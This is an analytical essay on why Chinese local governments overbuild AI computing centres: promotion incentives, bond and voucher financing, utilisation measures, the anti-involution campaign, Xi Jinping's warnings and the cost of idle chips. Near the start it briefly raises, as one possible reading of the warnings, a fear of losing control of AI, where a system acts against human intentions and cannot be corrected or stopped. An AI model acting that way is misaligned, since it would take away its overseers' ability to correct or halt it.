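# Beijing's warnings against AI overinvestment, and whether they restrain Chinese AI

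## Why Chinese local governments crowd into the same industries

Since July 2025, Chinese Communist Party general secretary Xi Jinping and several central agencies have repeatedly warned local governments against crowding into artificial intelligence and computing power. The warnings are typically about intelligent computing centres, which are data centres equipped mainly with AI chips. Provinces, cities and even counties have sponsored these centres, some of which have found few customers.

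Some observers see the warnings as economic discipline that does hold down spending on AI. Others think Beijing is moving money from bad projects to better ones and restraining little. Another suggestion is that Chinese leaders also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. That fear would be a reason to slow the companies that train the most capable models, whereas concern about waste is a reason to stop building half-empty data centres. Distinguishing these readings requires knowing why local governments overbuild.

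### The central bodies

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, just under 300 larger cities, and well over a thousand counties. Beijing sets the direction, but these local governments do most of the public spending. Five central bodies are relevant here.

The Communist Party's Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior officials, meets regularly to discuss the economy, and Xi also chairs the Party's Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs. The State Council, China's cabinet, decides what local governments may use their bonds for. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, has a say over large investment projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications and publishes figures on data-centre capacity. The National Financial Regulatory Administration supervises the banks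 that lend to local projects.

### What officials gain by following

Chinese mayors and local party secretaries are promoted by officials one level up, who look at growth, investment and finished projects. Economists often describe this system as a tournament between localities. *500 Intelligent Computing Centres Nationwide*, by the commentary account Saige Dadao (2026), applies the idea to computing. Beijing wants the country to be capable of supplying its own computing power, but a local government needs something it can deliver and report. A computing centre suits this need because the investment and the racks can be counted and the opening makes the news. Officials therefore count money invested, racks and processing capacity, while companies count hours of chip time sold and the cost of running a model. On this account, racks sit empty because officials are too diligent in carrying out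 their instructions.

Fear of falling behind neighbouring cities also pushes local governments into the same industries. Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) interviewed officials around the Yangtze delta for *Blindly Following for Fear of Being Left Behind, Building Even Where Demand Is Low?*, an article in Outlook, a weekly magazine of the state news agency Xinhua. The officials knew they should build within their means but said they worried about falling behind "brother cities". One manufacturing city with little local need for computing copied its neighbours' subsidy scheme and then could not give all the subsidies away. Another locality built a large computing centre when local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

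Local governments have also lost much of their income from land. Urban land in China belongs to the state, and for two decades local governments earned much of their income by selling long leases to developers. That income fell from a peak of about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the Ministry of Finance. The economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors argue in *Local Governments' AI Plans Should Avoid "Heavy Investment, Light Consumption"* (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026) that many local governments now see AI infrastructure as the successor to property, and hope to repeat the old cycle in which investment brought growth and growth brought revenue.

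They think the hope is mistaken because property and the trades around it employed tens of millions of people, while a data centre with a thousand AI chips needs a few dozen to run it. People who buy a new flat also buy furniture, appliances and often a car, and a data centre creates no such demand. Land also held its value as collateral for a long time, while AI chips lose theirs within three to five years. But building the centre raises that year's investment figure, on which superiors judge the official.

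Some local governments succeed, which encourages others to keep trying. *Computing Moves Down the Map* (Hu, Xu and Chen, 2026) reports that Zhongwei, a small city in the north-western region of Ningxia, signed contracts for eight very large computing centres worth 188.5 billion yuan. The city's economic output in the first half of 2026 was 32.4 billion yuan. Investment in information transmission rose by 525.9 per cent in those six months and made up nearly half of all investment in the city, up from 8.8 per cent the year before. But few of Zhongwei's imitators have any of its advantages. The city began trying to attract data centres in 2013, has cool, dry air and cheap land, and supplies some of its centres with solar power at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about half the price in eastern provinces.

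### How alike the plans are

Every five years, each level of government in China publishes a development plan. The research institute of Yicai, a Shanghai business news group, reviewed the 2026–2030 plans of 291 cities. *257 Cities Want a Low-Altitude Economy* (Qin, 2026) reports that 257 of them listed the "low-altitude economy" (drones, air taxis and light aviation) among their emerging or future industries, up from 23 five years earlier. According to Saige Dadao, the institute also found that 217 cities named high-end equipment, 212 new materials, 119 artificial intelligence, and 113 chips and semiconductors.

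AI appears in about four in ten city plans and ranks only fourteenth. That is a lot of cities for an industry that depends on scarce engineers and even scarcer chips, but cities crowd into some other industries even more. The institute also compared old and new plans for 285 cities and found that the average city had dropped about eight industries and added about eight, close to half the list. Cities most often named food processing and farming as their current main industries. Qin reasonably concludes that many of these lists are aspirational. Including a fashionable industry lets an official keep up, at least on paper, and avoid the risk of losing out in the next round of funding and appraisal.

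The provinces look even more alike. In August 2026 the Economic Daily, a central state newspaper, published a survey of the "future industries" in provincial plans. Almost every province had prioritized hydrogen, 29 included biomanufacturing, more than 20 chose embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), and about half named quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and 6G, according to MLex's *China Warns Against Duplication as Provinces Race into Future Industries* (2026). Two months earlier, Huxiu's *31 Provinces Answer the Same Question* (2026) found similar numbers, with 29 provinces choosing hydrogen, 28 biomanufacturing and 25 embodied intelligence.

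Huxiu also reports that the national plan for 2026–2030 lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence and 6G as future industries. The provinces were copying from Beijing, so the duplication that central leaders complain about is partly a response to their own plan.

Economic Information Daily's *Decoding the Provincial Five-Year Plans* (2026) found that all 31 provincial plans mention both AI and computing power, but it also describes a division of labour taking shape. Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Guangdong aim at the whole industry. Hebei and Guizhou, which host national data-centre clusters, stress computing supply. Guangxi, on the Vietnamese border, wants to be the centre for AI cooperation with south-east Asia, and its plan mentions AI 188 times. One analyst told the newspaper that provinces were positioning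 themselves around their own strengths.

This is a fair warning against reading too much into the counts, since a plan that mentions AI may promise a chip factory or a chatbot for the tax office. But the newspaper's evidence also comes from what provinces write about themselves, and a province can describe its strengths in its own way and still build the same centre as its neighbour. Targets that reward size encourage such duplication. For instance, Chongqing Municipal Government's *15th Five-Year Plan for Artificial Intelligence Development* (2026) promises that the core of the city's "intelligent economy" will exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030.

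### How a city pays for a computing centre

A mid-sized city that wants a centre with a thousand AI chips has several sources of money, and it usually combines them.

The owner is often a local government financing vehicle, a state company that the local government sets up to borrow and invest on its behalf. Sheng and colleagues write that governments and companies of this kind account for about 35 per cent of investment in intelligent computing centres. This suits the city because the company can borrow directly from banks, which the law does not let the city do.

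Banks want to see some capital in a project before they lend, and special-purpose bonds can supply it. Provinces issue these bonds for projects that should earn enough to repay them, and may use a limited part of the proceeds as a project's own capital, which lets the company borrow more. In December 2024 the State Council added computing equipment to the projects that can receive capital this way, and raised the ceiling on the use of bond money as capital from 25 to 30 per cent. Sheng and colleagues point out that these changes made it easier for local governments to spend more, only months before the warnings began.

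The city may add a construction subsidy from its ordinary budget. It may also use a guidance fund, which invests public money in companies alongside private investors, to attract AI firms that would then need computing power. These funds have become large and long-term. Huxiu reports that Anhui province now lets its government venture funds run for 20 years, and that Guangdong has a provincial fund on the scale of 100 billion yuan with no end date. The Fujian Provincial Government's *15th Five-Year Plan for Emerging and Future Industries* (2026) lists a group of government funds of similar size among the province's achievements.

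Once the centre is running, the city still needs tenants, so it hands out compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. Wang and colleagues found that a southern city gives one company up to 10 million yuan a year, while a north-eastern provincial capital caps the amount at 1 million. Some of the richest cities in the Yangtze delta cover half the bill, and companies can sometimes combine vouchers from more than one level of government. Sheng and colleagues put the yearly voucher totals at about 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million in Shenzhen and 50 million in Hubei. When a tenant uses a voucher at the city's own centre, the city is funding both the centre and part of the tenant's bill.

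Central rules already set conditions for local governments and state companies that want to build such centres, but localities have found ways round them. In some places a private company leads the project, builds part of the capacity, leases the rest and agrees to help bring in other firms. Elsewhere a state company buys servers and rents them out without formally building a centre. The head of one state company in eastern China told Wang and colleagues that this avoided the regulators' informal instructions, put less strain on cash and left the company owning the chips.

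#### If the customers do not come

The local state company takes the first loss. Another manager told Wang and colleagues, with some bitterness, that the government wanted computing power cheap enough to attract firms, and that the state company had to supply it because private operators would not at that price. The subsidy went to the users, while the company could cover its running costs but not the depreciation of its equipment.

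The main problem is depreciation. If a centre's chips cost 500 million yuan and last five years, the owner loses 100 million yuan a year whether or not anybody rents them. A toll road with little traffic can still earn back its cost if traffic grows later, but by the time demand for the chips arrives, a newer generation will do the same work for less.

The city owns the company and will be reluctant to let it default, and banks and bondholders finance both. By the time the debt becomes a problem, the official who opened the centre may well have moved to another post. Sheng and colleagues want Beijing to forbid localities to cover the bonds of computing projects from the general budget, and to make banks stress-test their loans to such projects. Projects end sooner when a private investor behind them fails. Early in 2026, Nongshang Environment halted all work at a computing centre in Guangzhou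 after its money ran out and shareholders did not pay in their capital, Saige Dadao reports.

Yicai's November 2026 editorial, *Use Market Mechanisms to Resolve the Structural Contradictions in Computing Supply*, argues that local state companies misjudge risk. Demand for AI computing is still changing quickly, so some investments will fail whoever makes them. Commercial operators allow for this by writing off their chips fast. According to the editorial, local state companies instead treat a computing centre as infrastructure with a steady rent, buy chips without asking who will use them, and end up with bad assets. Retained profits, a share of the tax and a contribution to GDP make these investments attractive. The editorial may overstate private operators' caution, since Sheng and colleagues note that some cloud companies have extended the accounting life of their AI chips to six years.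 Even so, the contrast explains why the same technical uncertainty does more damage to a city's finances than to a private operator's.

### Three ways to measure use

Arguments about whether China has too much computing power often go wrong because people compare different measures. There are three in common use.

*Rack occupancy* is the share of a data centre's racks (the metal cabinets that hold servers) with equipment installed in them. It does not show whether the equipment is switched on. *Card-hour use* is the share of available chip time that is actually used. A thousand AI chips, or "cards", offer 24,000 card-hours a day, and if customers take 12,000 of them the figure is 50 per cent. *GPU utilisation* is how much of the installed chips' capacity is at work on average, counting idle hours as zero. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the usual kind of AI chip.)

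A data centre might have 100 racks, 60 of them full, with customers using each installed chip for twelve hours a day at 40 per cent of its capacity. Rack occupancy would then be 60 per cent, card-hour use 50 per cent and GPU utilisation 20 per cent. All three figures are correct, but an official defending the centre will quote rack occupancy, while a critic will quote GPU utilisation.

The way operators lease their space widens the gap. Hu and colleagues describe four kinds of lease in Zhongwei: chips alone, complete servers, racks for the customer's own servers, or an entire building. China Mobile's data centre there leases mostly racks and buildings. Such a landlord knows how many racks it has let, but the tenant owns the chips and knows how heavily it uses them.

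Server utilisation rates can also understate how much of a data centre's planned capacity is idle. Sheng and colleagues cite a thousand-chip centre in eastern China where equipment filled less than half the racks and the installed servers were less than 40 per cent used. Together, these figures imply that less than a fifth of the planned capacity was in use.

### Involution and the campaign against it

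Chinese officials call this problem involution (*neijuan*, literally "rolling inward"), meaning competition so intense that participants put in more and more for no gain. The term comes from anthropology, where Clifford Geertz used it in the 1960s to describe rice farming in Java that absorbed ever more labour without making anyone richer. Around 2020, Chinese students and office workers began using it to describe their own lives. Officials now apply it to price wars, duplicated projects and local subsidy races. They also use a related phrase, "disorderly competition", for firms or localities rushing into one industry without regard to demand or local conditions.

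Sun (2025), in *Breaking "Involution", Building "New Quality"*, explains the mechanism as a prisoner's dilemma, using the summer 2025 food-delivery price war as the example. Delivery platforms offered meals for almost nothing, and a tea shop in Nanjing was overwhelmed with orders but made hardly any money. No platform could stop discounting alone without losing customers to the others.

Compute vouchers work in much the same way. If only one of two cities offers them, it may win an AI company from the other. If both do, the company settles where it would have gone without vouchers, near engineers and customers, and both cities have paid. One chip-design software firm that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai told Wang and colleagues that Shanghai's industry and its opportunities to try out products mattered more than computing subsidies. Each city still has a reason to keep offering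 vouchers as long as its neighbour does, so appeals to local good sense achieve little and the central government ends up dealing with the problem.

The Politburo took up the term "involution" on 30 July 2024. According to Xinhua's official English account, *CPC Leadership Sets Out Economic Priorities for 2nd Half of 2024* (2024), the leaders called for industry "self-discipline to prevent vicious 'involution' competition" and for smoother ways to close outdated and inefficient capacity. They addressed this demand to companies, and in the same paragraph paired it with a call to cultivate emerging and future industries.

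Caixin's *Politburo Pledge to Curb "Vicious Competition" Sparks Hope* (2024) reported that the car industry welcomed the pledge and hoped it would end a long price war in the world's largest car market. But the price war continued. In May 2025 BYD, the biggest Chinese maker of electric cars, cut prices on 22 models by as much as 34 per cent, and rivals followed.

Prices were falling well beyond the car industry. Producer prices, which factories charge for their goods, were 0.8 per cent lower in July 2024 than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. In both June and July 2025, they were down 3.6 per cent on the year. Overcapacity was only part of the reason, since the Politburo had noted in 2024 that domestic demand was too weak. The government found it hard to raise household spending, but it could at least try to limit how much factories and local governments built.

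In December 2024 the Central Economic Work Conference, the leadership's yearly meeting on the economy, extended the campaign from companies to the conduct of local governments. The campaign intensified in summer 2025. On 1 July Xi chaired a meeting of the Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs that called for steps against disorderly low-price competition and for more openness in how localities attract investment, according to People's Daily's *Xi: Advance Building of Unified Market* (2025). On 30 July the Politburo promised to manage disorderly competition among firms and control capacity in key industries, which The Standard's *China's Top Leaders Vow Support for Economy, Crackdown on Disorderly Competition* linked to a campaign against deflation. Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at Yuekai Securities, told Li (2025), in *Curbing Cutthroat Competition High on Agenda*, that the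 drive had entered "substantive implementation".

At a press conference on 1 August, two days after the Politburo met, the NDRC addressed the subsidy race among local governments. It promised a single national standard for investment promotion that would spell out what they may and may not offer companies, according to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out "Involution" and Unfair Competition* (2025). Xi had already raised the question of overinvestment in AI in mid-July, when he asked whether every province really needed to develop it.

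## What Xi Jinping and central agencies have said since July 2025

Xi questioned local AI plans at the Central Urban Work Conference, held in Beijing in mid-July 2025, the first in ten years. The conference was about how Chinese cities should grow, and Xi mentioned AI while discussing the projects that local leaders launch. "It's always the same few things," he complained, naming artificial intelligence, computing power and new-energy vehicles (mostly electric cars). "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, put the remarks on its front page on 17 July, as Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) reported the next day.

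Xi also told officials to consider how much debt a place had run up, as well as its economic growth and the number of big projects it had built. If superiors did so, a half-empty data centre would count against the official who opened it.

Xi directed his question at local governments and the projects they sponsor. He did not criticise any company that trains AI models, and by asking about "every" province he left room for some provinces to go ahead, though he did not say which. Bloomberg Law linked the rebuke to deflation at home and trade tensions abroad. That is plausible, especially for electric cars, where a price war was under way, but it is the outlet's explanation. Xi himself pointed to debt as the cost.

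### The speech as Qiushi printed it

Six months later, Qiushi, the flagship journal of the Party's Central Committee, published the speech. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at Central Urban Work Conference to be published* (2026) had announced this a day earlier, on 15 January. Officials and Party members study such texts, and within days the propaganda department of Beijing Normal University had reprinted the whole speech in its weekly study materials.

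The full printed text of the speech, dated 14 July 2025, omits both the question about AI and the remark about counting debt alongside growth. It does not mention artificial intelligence, computing power or new-energy vehicles.

The English version of Qiushi (2026) does include a more general rule. Under the third of his five principles for urban development, Xi tells cities to build on their own resources, develop along different lines from one another and "avoid homogeneous competition", meaning competition between cities in the same industries. This is close to what he had complained about in July.

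Xi devotes one sentence to debt, saying that the central leadership has already given clear instructions on managing local debt and defusing "hidden" debt, and asking officials to carry them out. Local governments keep hidden debt off their own books, often by borrowing through local state companies. Near the end, Xi calls for a "correct view of performance", a stock phrase that tells officials not to chase results that only look impressive to their superiors.

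The question is probably missing from the Qiushi text for one of two reasons. Qiushi often prints leaders' speeches long after the event, and editors may have cut the passage. Or Xi may have departed from his prepared text, and People's Daily recorded the aside. The question's chatty wording fits the second explanation better, since nothing in the Qiushi text sounds like it, but editing could have produced the same text.

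Either way, people who studied the speech in 2026 read the rule without the example. A mayor with a wind farm nearby could decide from that text that a computing centre was the kind of distinctive local industry Xi wanted, a conclusion that would be harder to draw from the front page of People's Daily.

This does not mean Xi withdrew the warning. A rule against homogeneous competition covers computing centres along with everything else, and other parts of the speech argue strongly for caution. Xi says that China's urbanisation is moving from rapid growth to stability, that cities should now improve what they have instead of expanding, and that relying on income from land is "difficult to sustain". He also warns against being "divorced from reality" and rushing for quick success, although that passage is about moving people into towns and does not concern industry.

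Cities that wanted to build could also find support in the speech. Xi asks them to cultivate emerging industries, prepare for future ones and keep making breakthroughs in "new quality productive forces", his term for growth driven by advanced technology. He wants city governments to follow the trend towards digital and intelligent technology in their own administration, and he wants the system for evaluating cities to encourage officials to take initiative, which in many places has meant launching projects.

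Four days before the speech appeared, Xi had given the Party's discipline inspectors a list of central policies to check on. Xinhua reported that the list included developing new quality productive forces "according to local conditions", building a unified national market and reducing hidden local debt. Xi wanted the checks to be specific and regular, and he reminded the inspectors that local leadership posts would begin to change hands that year. The list does not mention AI. But discipline inspectors can end an official's career, so officials have more reason to heed "local conditions" and "hidden debt" on the inspectors' list than in a speech about cities.

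### A caution attached to a plan for spreading AI

On 29 August 2025, about six weeks after the urban conference, NDRC official Zhang Kailin told reporters that China would avoid disorderly competition in AI and a rush by localities into the field. Zhang said provinces should instead develop AI according to their own resources and industrial strengths.

The briefing was meant to explain "AI Plus", the State Council's new plan for spreading AI through the economy, so Zhang was advising provinces on how to carry out an expansion that Beijing had just ordered. His advice was also broader than Xi's complaint about new projects. A province can follow the plan by helping its existing factories adopt AI, without building a computing centre.

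Xi addressed both AI and involution-style competition in a speech at the Central Economic Work Conference on 10 December 2025. Qiushi published part of it the following February as *Key Tasks in Current Economic Work*. According to Xinhua's summary of the article, Xi called for deepening and extending AI Plus and improving AI governance. Under a separate heading, on reform, he called for new regulations on the unified national market and a thorough clean-up of involution-style competition. The summary does not connect the two, so it does not show how far the clean-up applies to AI.

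He also wanted total investment to stop falling, so he proposed somewhat more investment from the central budget, continued use of state policy-lending tools, and better management of the projects that local governments fund with special-purpose bonds, which include computing centres. "Better management" could mean stricter approval of computing centres, but provincial leaders who have to revive investment and spread AI have an obvious reason to propose them.

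Xi was more selective about where to concentrate scientific research, naming three international innovation centres: Beijing with its neighbours Tianjin and Hebei, Shanghai with the Yangtze delta, and the area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao. Most provinces lie outside all three. The summary lists no comparable centres for computing power.

### Xi in Ulanqab

Xi's most pointed warning since the urban conference came on 16 October 2026, during a visit to Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where Beijing wants computing centres built. The city has cool weather, plentiful wind and solar power and a fast fibre link to Beijing. It is one of the hubs of "East Data, West Computing", the national programme to process data from the crowded eastern provinces in places with more land and energy. By the time Xi arrived, Ulanqab had signed contracts for 109 computing-centre projects, according to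 Xinhua's commentary *The General Secretary Inspects the Green Computing Industry* (2026).

Xinhua's *Xi Jinping Inspects Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia* (2026) is almost all encouragement. Xi told his hosts to run finished computing centres efficiently and complete the rest on schedule. He wanted the region to attract related industries and keep using its strength in computing to support wider development. He told project managers, technicians and development zone staff that the computing industry was in a stage of accelerating growth, with "broad prospects", and asked them to plan computing together with electricity and water.

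Only one passage in the dispatch could restrain anyone. In it, Xi said that natural resources differ greatly across China and told local governments in all regions to hold a correct view of performance, work from their own conditions and use their comparative advantages. In the same sentence, he told them to keep up with the times and seize opportunities.

*Xi Inspects Inner Mongolia* (2026), published two days later by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports sharper words from Xi that are not in this dispatch. It cites a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency that quoted Chinese state media. In this account, Xi said he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in together and in the end everyone scatters. He said involution was also a problem, and described it as blind competition and development without regard to one's own conditions.

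This evidence is weaker than an official text because the wording has passed through two Taiwanese news organisations. But it is a direct quotation and fits what Xi had said in 2025. It may also have reached the public in a similar way to his July 2025 remarks, when the memorable words appeared in a newspaper account but not in the formal text.

According to Newtalk, Xi was talking about new quality productive forces and several leading industries, so he was not singling out computing, even though he was visiting a computing hub. He said a collapse would do more damage to enthusiasm, presumably that of the local officials and companies he wants to keep investing in new technology. If so, he was asking for restraint partly so that the wider effort would last.

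Newtalk called the warning rare and blamed provinces that copy one another in pursuit of central subsidies. Xi had made much the same complaint fifteen months earlier, but this time he made it while urging a local government to finish its computing centres. The two positions are compatible if his answer to the July 2025 question is that only some provinces should build computing centres. Ulanqab would then be a suitable place for them, because it is in the national plan and has cheap power.

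State media did little to pass the warning on. China News Service's *Broad Prospects!* (2026) took its title from Xi's praise and traced his support for computing infrastructure back to 2021. It did quote the national plan for 2026–2030, which calls for computing facilities to be built in a coordinated and "orderly" way, and explained that coordination means planning for the country as a whole while using local strengths. Xinhua's commentary came closer to the warning. It acknowledged a "wave" of enthusiasm and argued that regions should plan scientifically, join the national computing network and develop differently from one another. But it presented Ulanqab, a resource-dependent city turned computing hub, as a useful example of developing according to local conditions, which officials elsewhere might well take as advice to follow Ulanqab.

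### Two statements in November 2026

On 3 November Xiao Yuanqi, of the National Financial Regulatory Administration, spoke about AI investment around the world. A bank regulator can worry about a global boom, and about what it might do to Chinese banks and markets, without holding any particular view of a computing centre in Gansu. His remarks show that a senior financial official was paying attention to AI investment, but they are poor evidence of a policy towards Chinese local governments.

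An article in Study Times on 25 November was directly about local governments and contained more detailed criticism than any of the other statements. The financial site JRJ excerpted the article as *Computing Supply Must Avoid a Headlong Rush* (2026). Study Times belongs to the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and its articles often explain or test official thinking but are not instructions.

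The author argues that China's older, general-purpose data centres risk a surplus of low-power racks, while advanced AI computing is in short supply. Owners cannot fill an empty hall with AI servers without new power and cooling, because a traditional rack might supply five kilowatts, whereas a single server with eight powerful AI chips can draw ten.

The author also distinguishes between buyers. The largest internet companies have bought advanced chips and run them at full load to train models and serve their own AI products. Local state companies have bought mid-range and low-end chips that cannot keep up as large models grow. A model too large for one chip's memory has to be split across many, and slow connections between the chips delay the work. Customers may also have to rewrite software for an unfamiliar chip, which the author describes as costly and difficult.

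The article attributes the mismatch partly to the turnover of chip generations and partly to local governments. In the early years, many of them rushed to secure land and resources as an "entry ticket" to the industry, without thinking enough about who would use the chips. The article warns that the resulting debts could even become a wider financial risk.

Even this author expects the computing industry to keep growing. The author proposes letting the market play the decisive role in allocating resources, with stronger central management of the economy to prevent another rush. These proposals are in tension. Under market discipline, local state companies would bear their own losses, but central management would stop some projects before they began, perhaps including some that would have found customers.

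### Where the statements agree and differ

All these statements except Xiao's concern how local governments develop industry, and all of them come with support for more AI or more advanced technology generally. Xi does not criticise any developer of large models in his statements. The Study Times article discusses the big internet companies and presents them as the buyers who made the right decisions.

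The reasons given for caution are all economic. In July 2025 Xi was concerned about debt, and in Ulanqab about the discouragement that follows a collapse. The Study Times article warned about unsuitable chips and the finances of local state companies. Xi has spoken about AI safety on other occasions, but in these warnings he did not give it as a reason to build fewer computing centres.

Of these statements, Xi's carry by far the most authority, but his formal texts are the least specific. His bluntest remarks reached the public through newspapers. The Study Times article explains which centres fail and why, but its author cannot order anyone to stop building them.

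Xi's main test is whether a project suits local conditions, but he has not said how a province should apply it. Almost any local government can find some condition in its favour. Ningxia can cite its cheap solar power, Shanghai its engineers, and a manufacturing city its factories that might one day need AI. The Study Times article suggests asking whether the owner had customers in mind before it bought the chips, a harder test that many of the half-empty centres would have failed.

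## The view that economic discipline is the real restraint

The simplest reading of the warnings is that Beijing is worried about financial losses, as it says. Local governments are building computing centres that will not pay for themselves, local state companies and their banks will bear the losses, and the central government wants to stop this before the losses get large.

On this view, debt and poor returns are enough to explain the warnings, without a fear of losing control of AI. Xi and the central agencies give economic reasons for caution, such as debt and duplicated projects, and they address local officials, whose decisions cause much of the waste. Chinese economists and state newspapers propose remedies that would find customers and earn more from each chip, and a government that wanted less AI would be unlikely to choose those remedies. Officials have also made the same complaint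 about solar panels and electric cars, where loss of human control is not a concern.

No single author makes the whole argument. Most of the account of the economic danger comes from Sheng Songcheng and co-authors, and the history and figures come from other writers. The conclusion about loss of control goes beyond what these writers argue.

### Empty data centres before ChatGPT

Chinese specialists were worrying about empty data centres before large language models became famous. China Electronics News (2022), a trade newspaper, reported in April that data centres in western China had filled less than half of their racks, although places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had begun building large ones six or seven years earlier. Two months later Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, told the China Securities Journal that reducing vacancy in the central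 and western regions was one of the starting points of the East Data, West Computing programme (Yang and He, 2022).

In early 2022, when officials wanted data centres to be fuller, the centres mostly stored files and ran ordinary software. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November, so fear of powerful AI cannot explain why officials wanted this.

AI centres drew the same complaint. Guo Liang, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, told China News Service (2024) that national policy was to build infrastructure "moderately ahead" of demand, which did not mean building blindly. Guo said a centre does little for the local economy if local industry does not use it. CAICT's *AI Computing Infrastructure Empowerment Research Report* (November 2025) found large differences in how heavily centres were used and singled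 out those led by local governments or state platforms as needing to become more useful.

The ownership of computing centres helps explain why Beijing addresses local officials. Guo Jin (2026), in *Making 500 Intelligent Computing Centres Useful and Profitable*, divides operators into four groups. The three state telecom carriers have 28 per cent of the market and make money overall. Public cloud companies have 25 per cent and are close to profit. Independent computing-service companies have 22 per cent; the leading ones make good profits, while the smaller ones lose heavily. Local state platforms have the remaining share, about a quarter, and together with the smaller independents they hold most of the idle capacity.

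Sheng and colleagues put the share of governments and local state companies higher, at about 35 per cent, but they count investors in computing centres, while Guo Jin counts operators. They also do not make clear whether the 35 per cent is a share of the money or of the number of investors. By either estimate, local governments are responsible for a large minority of the building and probably a larger share of the waste.

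Private companies have made the same mistake. *Three Years of Hoarding Chips* (Li Xiaonian, 2026) describes Hongbo, a lottery-ticket printing company that moved into AI computing and whose shares rose by almost 600 per cent in 2023. Its computing revenue fell by 91 per cent in the first half of 2026, and its main computing subsidiary now owes more than it owns. *Chine. Des centres de données vides* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a similar case at Lotus Holdings, China's largest maker of monosodium glutamate. Lotus ordered several thousand extra graphics cards in December 2025, then lost several customers, and in July 2026 the new cards were still in their packaging.

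These companies answered to shareholders, not local officials, so local officials' incentives cannot fully explain the overbuilding. But the companies' losses make the economic explanation more believable. A government that saw a lottery printer and a seasoning company lose money on AI chips would have reason to worry about its local state companies doing the same with borrowed money.

### Why a computing centre cannot replace property

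In an August 2026 article, Sheng, who heads the research institute of the China Chief Economist Forum, and his co-authors Wang Heng and Long Yu explain why the losses could be serious. The three economists compare computing centres with property on jobs, household spending, public revenue and value as a financial asset, and find the centres much worse on all four.

Building more computing centres cannot replace the jobs lost in property. China has a little over 500 intelligent computing centres in operation. Even if each employed a hundred people, which is generous for the smaller ones, they would provide only about 50,000 jobs, compared with the tens of millions that property once supported. A city that moves its investment from housing to computing will therefore still have unemployed builders.

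It will not get much local spending either, since most of the cost of a computing centre is chips, which few cities make. Sheng and colleagues add that cities pay for compute vouchers and construction subsidies with money that could have gone to consumer vouchers, trade-in schemes or welfare, which they think would do far more for spending. They also have an economic concern about AI itself, which is that it will replace customer-service staff and clerks faster than it creates jobs those people can do, and that households will then spend less.

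A mayor may care most about the effect on public revenue. When a developer leased land, the city received the money upfront and could spend it on roads and schools, which made the next plot more valuable. It also collected taxes as the flats were built and sold. A computing centre requires the city to pay first, through subsidies and bonds, and then wait for rent from customers who may never come. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the centres earn too little to sustain this spending.

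The city is left owning chips, which are far worse collateral than land. The chips are depreciated over three to five years, but Sheng and colleagues think their effective life may be only two or three. Li Xiaonian says a centre needs five to eight years to recover its cost. Ferrario reports an average of eight, and adds that customers usually sign for a single year. Even a well-run centre's chips can therefore become obsolete before it has paid for them.

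Local officials are familiar with the comparison to property. Shi Ke, a member of China's top political advisory body, warned early in 2026 that computing centres could become "digital unfinished buildings", a reference to the half-built apartment blocks that bankrupt developers left behind. Hu Rong, who chairs a local state company that runs computing facilities in the eastern city of Wuhu, said the most dangerous sign was people speculating in AI chips as if they were houses. Both remarks appear in *Beware the Computing Bubble* (2026), by the commentary account Keji Sishao.

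Not all chips lose their value quickly. Guo Jin reports that some top models can still be worth 70 per cent of their original price after five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that rents for Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip released in 2022, had risen by 40 per cent as demand for AI surged. Scarcity can keep a good chip valuable long after its successor appears. At the cheap end, however, Li Xiaonian cites a data-centre company whose monthly rent for a basic computing node fell from 30,000 yuan to under 6,000. Local state companies have tended to buy mid-range and low-end chips, so they are more exposed to this fall than the big internet companies.

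### What an hour of chip time costs

A much-cited centre in western China shows how quickly low use can lead to losses. It was designed for about 1,000 AI chips and costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Equipment fills less than half of its racks, and customers use less than 30 per cent of what is installed. Sheng and colleagues take the case from the website of Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper. *China's Computing Surplus Is a False Problem*, by the commentary account Xinzhi Guanchasuo (2026), also credits that newspaper, and Keji Sishao repeats the numbers without a source. All three appear to describe the same centre, so their agreement does not show that it is typical.

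A thousand chips running all year would provide 8.76 million card-hours. If half the racks are full and customers use 30 per cent of the installed equipment, they use 15 per cent of those hours, or about 1.3 million. A running cost of 30 million yuan then works out at about 23 yuan for each hour used. The true cost is higher, because the centre spends more than 30 million yuan and its occupancy and usage rates are both below the figures used here.

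If the centre charged 7 yuan per card-hour, near the quoted price for an A800, an older Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, it would earn about 9 million yuan a year and lose at least 21 million, before the cost of the chips. To cover its running costs, it would have to sell about 4.3 million card-hours a year, or 49 per cent of its capacity.

The calculation assumes that the two rates can be multiplied, which is right if 1,000 chips is the planned total and some of them have yet to be installed in the empty racks. If all 1,000 are already installed and the empty racks are spare, customers use up to 30 per cent of the total and each hour costs about 11 yuan, still well above 7.

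It also assumes that "use" means card-hour use. If the word means GPU utilisation, the centre's finances could be better, since a customer who rents a server for a month pays for the whole month even if they barely use it.

The price is uncertain too. Liu Xiaolei, an analyst at the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, told Yicai Global that actual transaction prices in China are opaque and equipment specifications vary (*Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, 2026). Shanghai Metals Market's monthly A800 price series (2026) includes the chips' electricity and 13 per cent value-added tax but leaves out operation and maintenance. If the 7 yuan price includes the same tax, the owner keeps about 6.2 yuan and needs 55 per cent use to cover its running costs.

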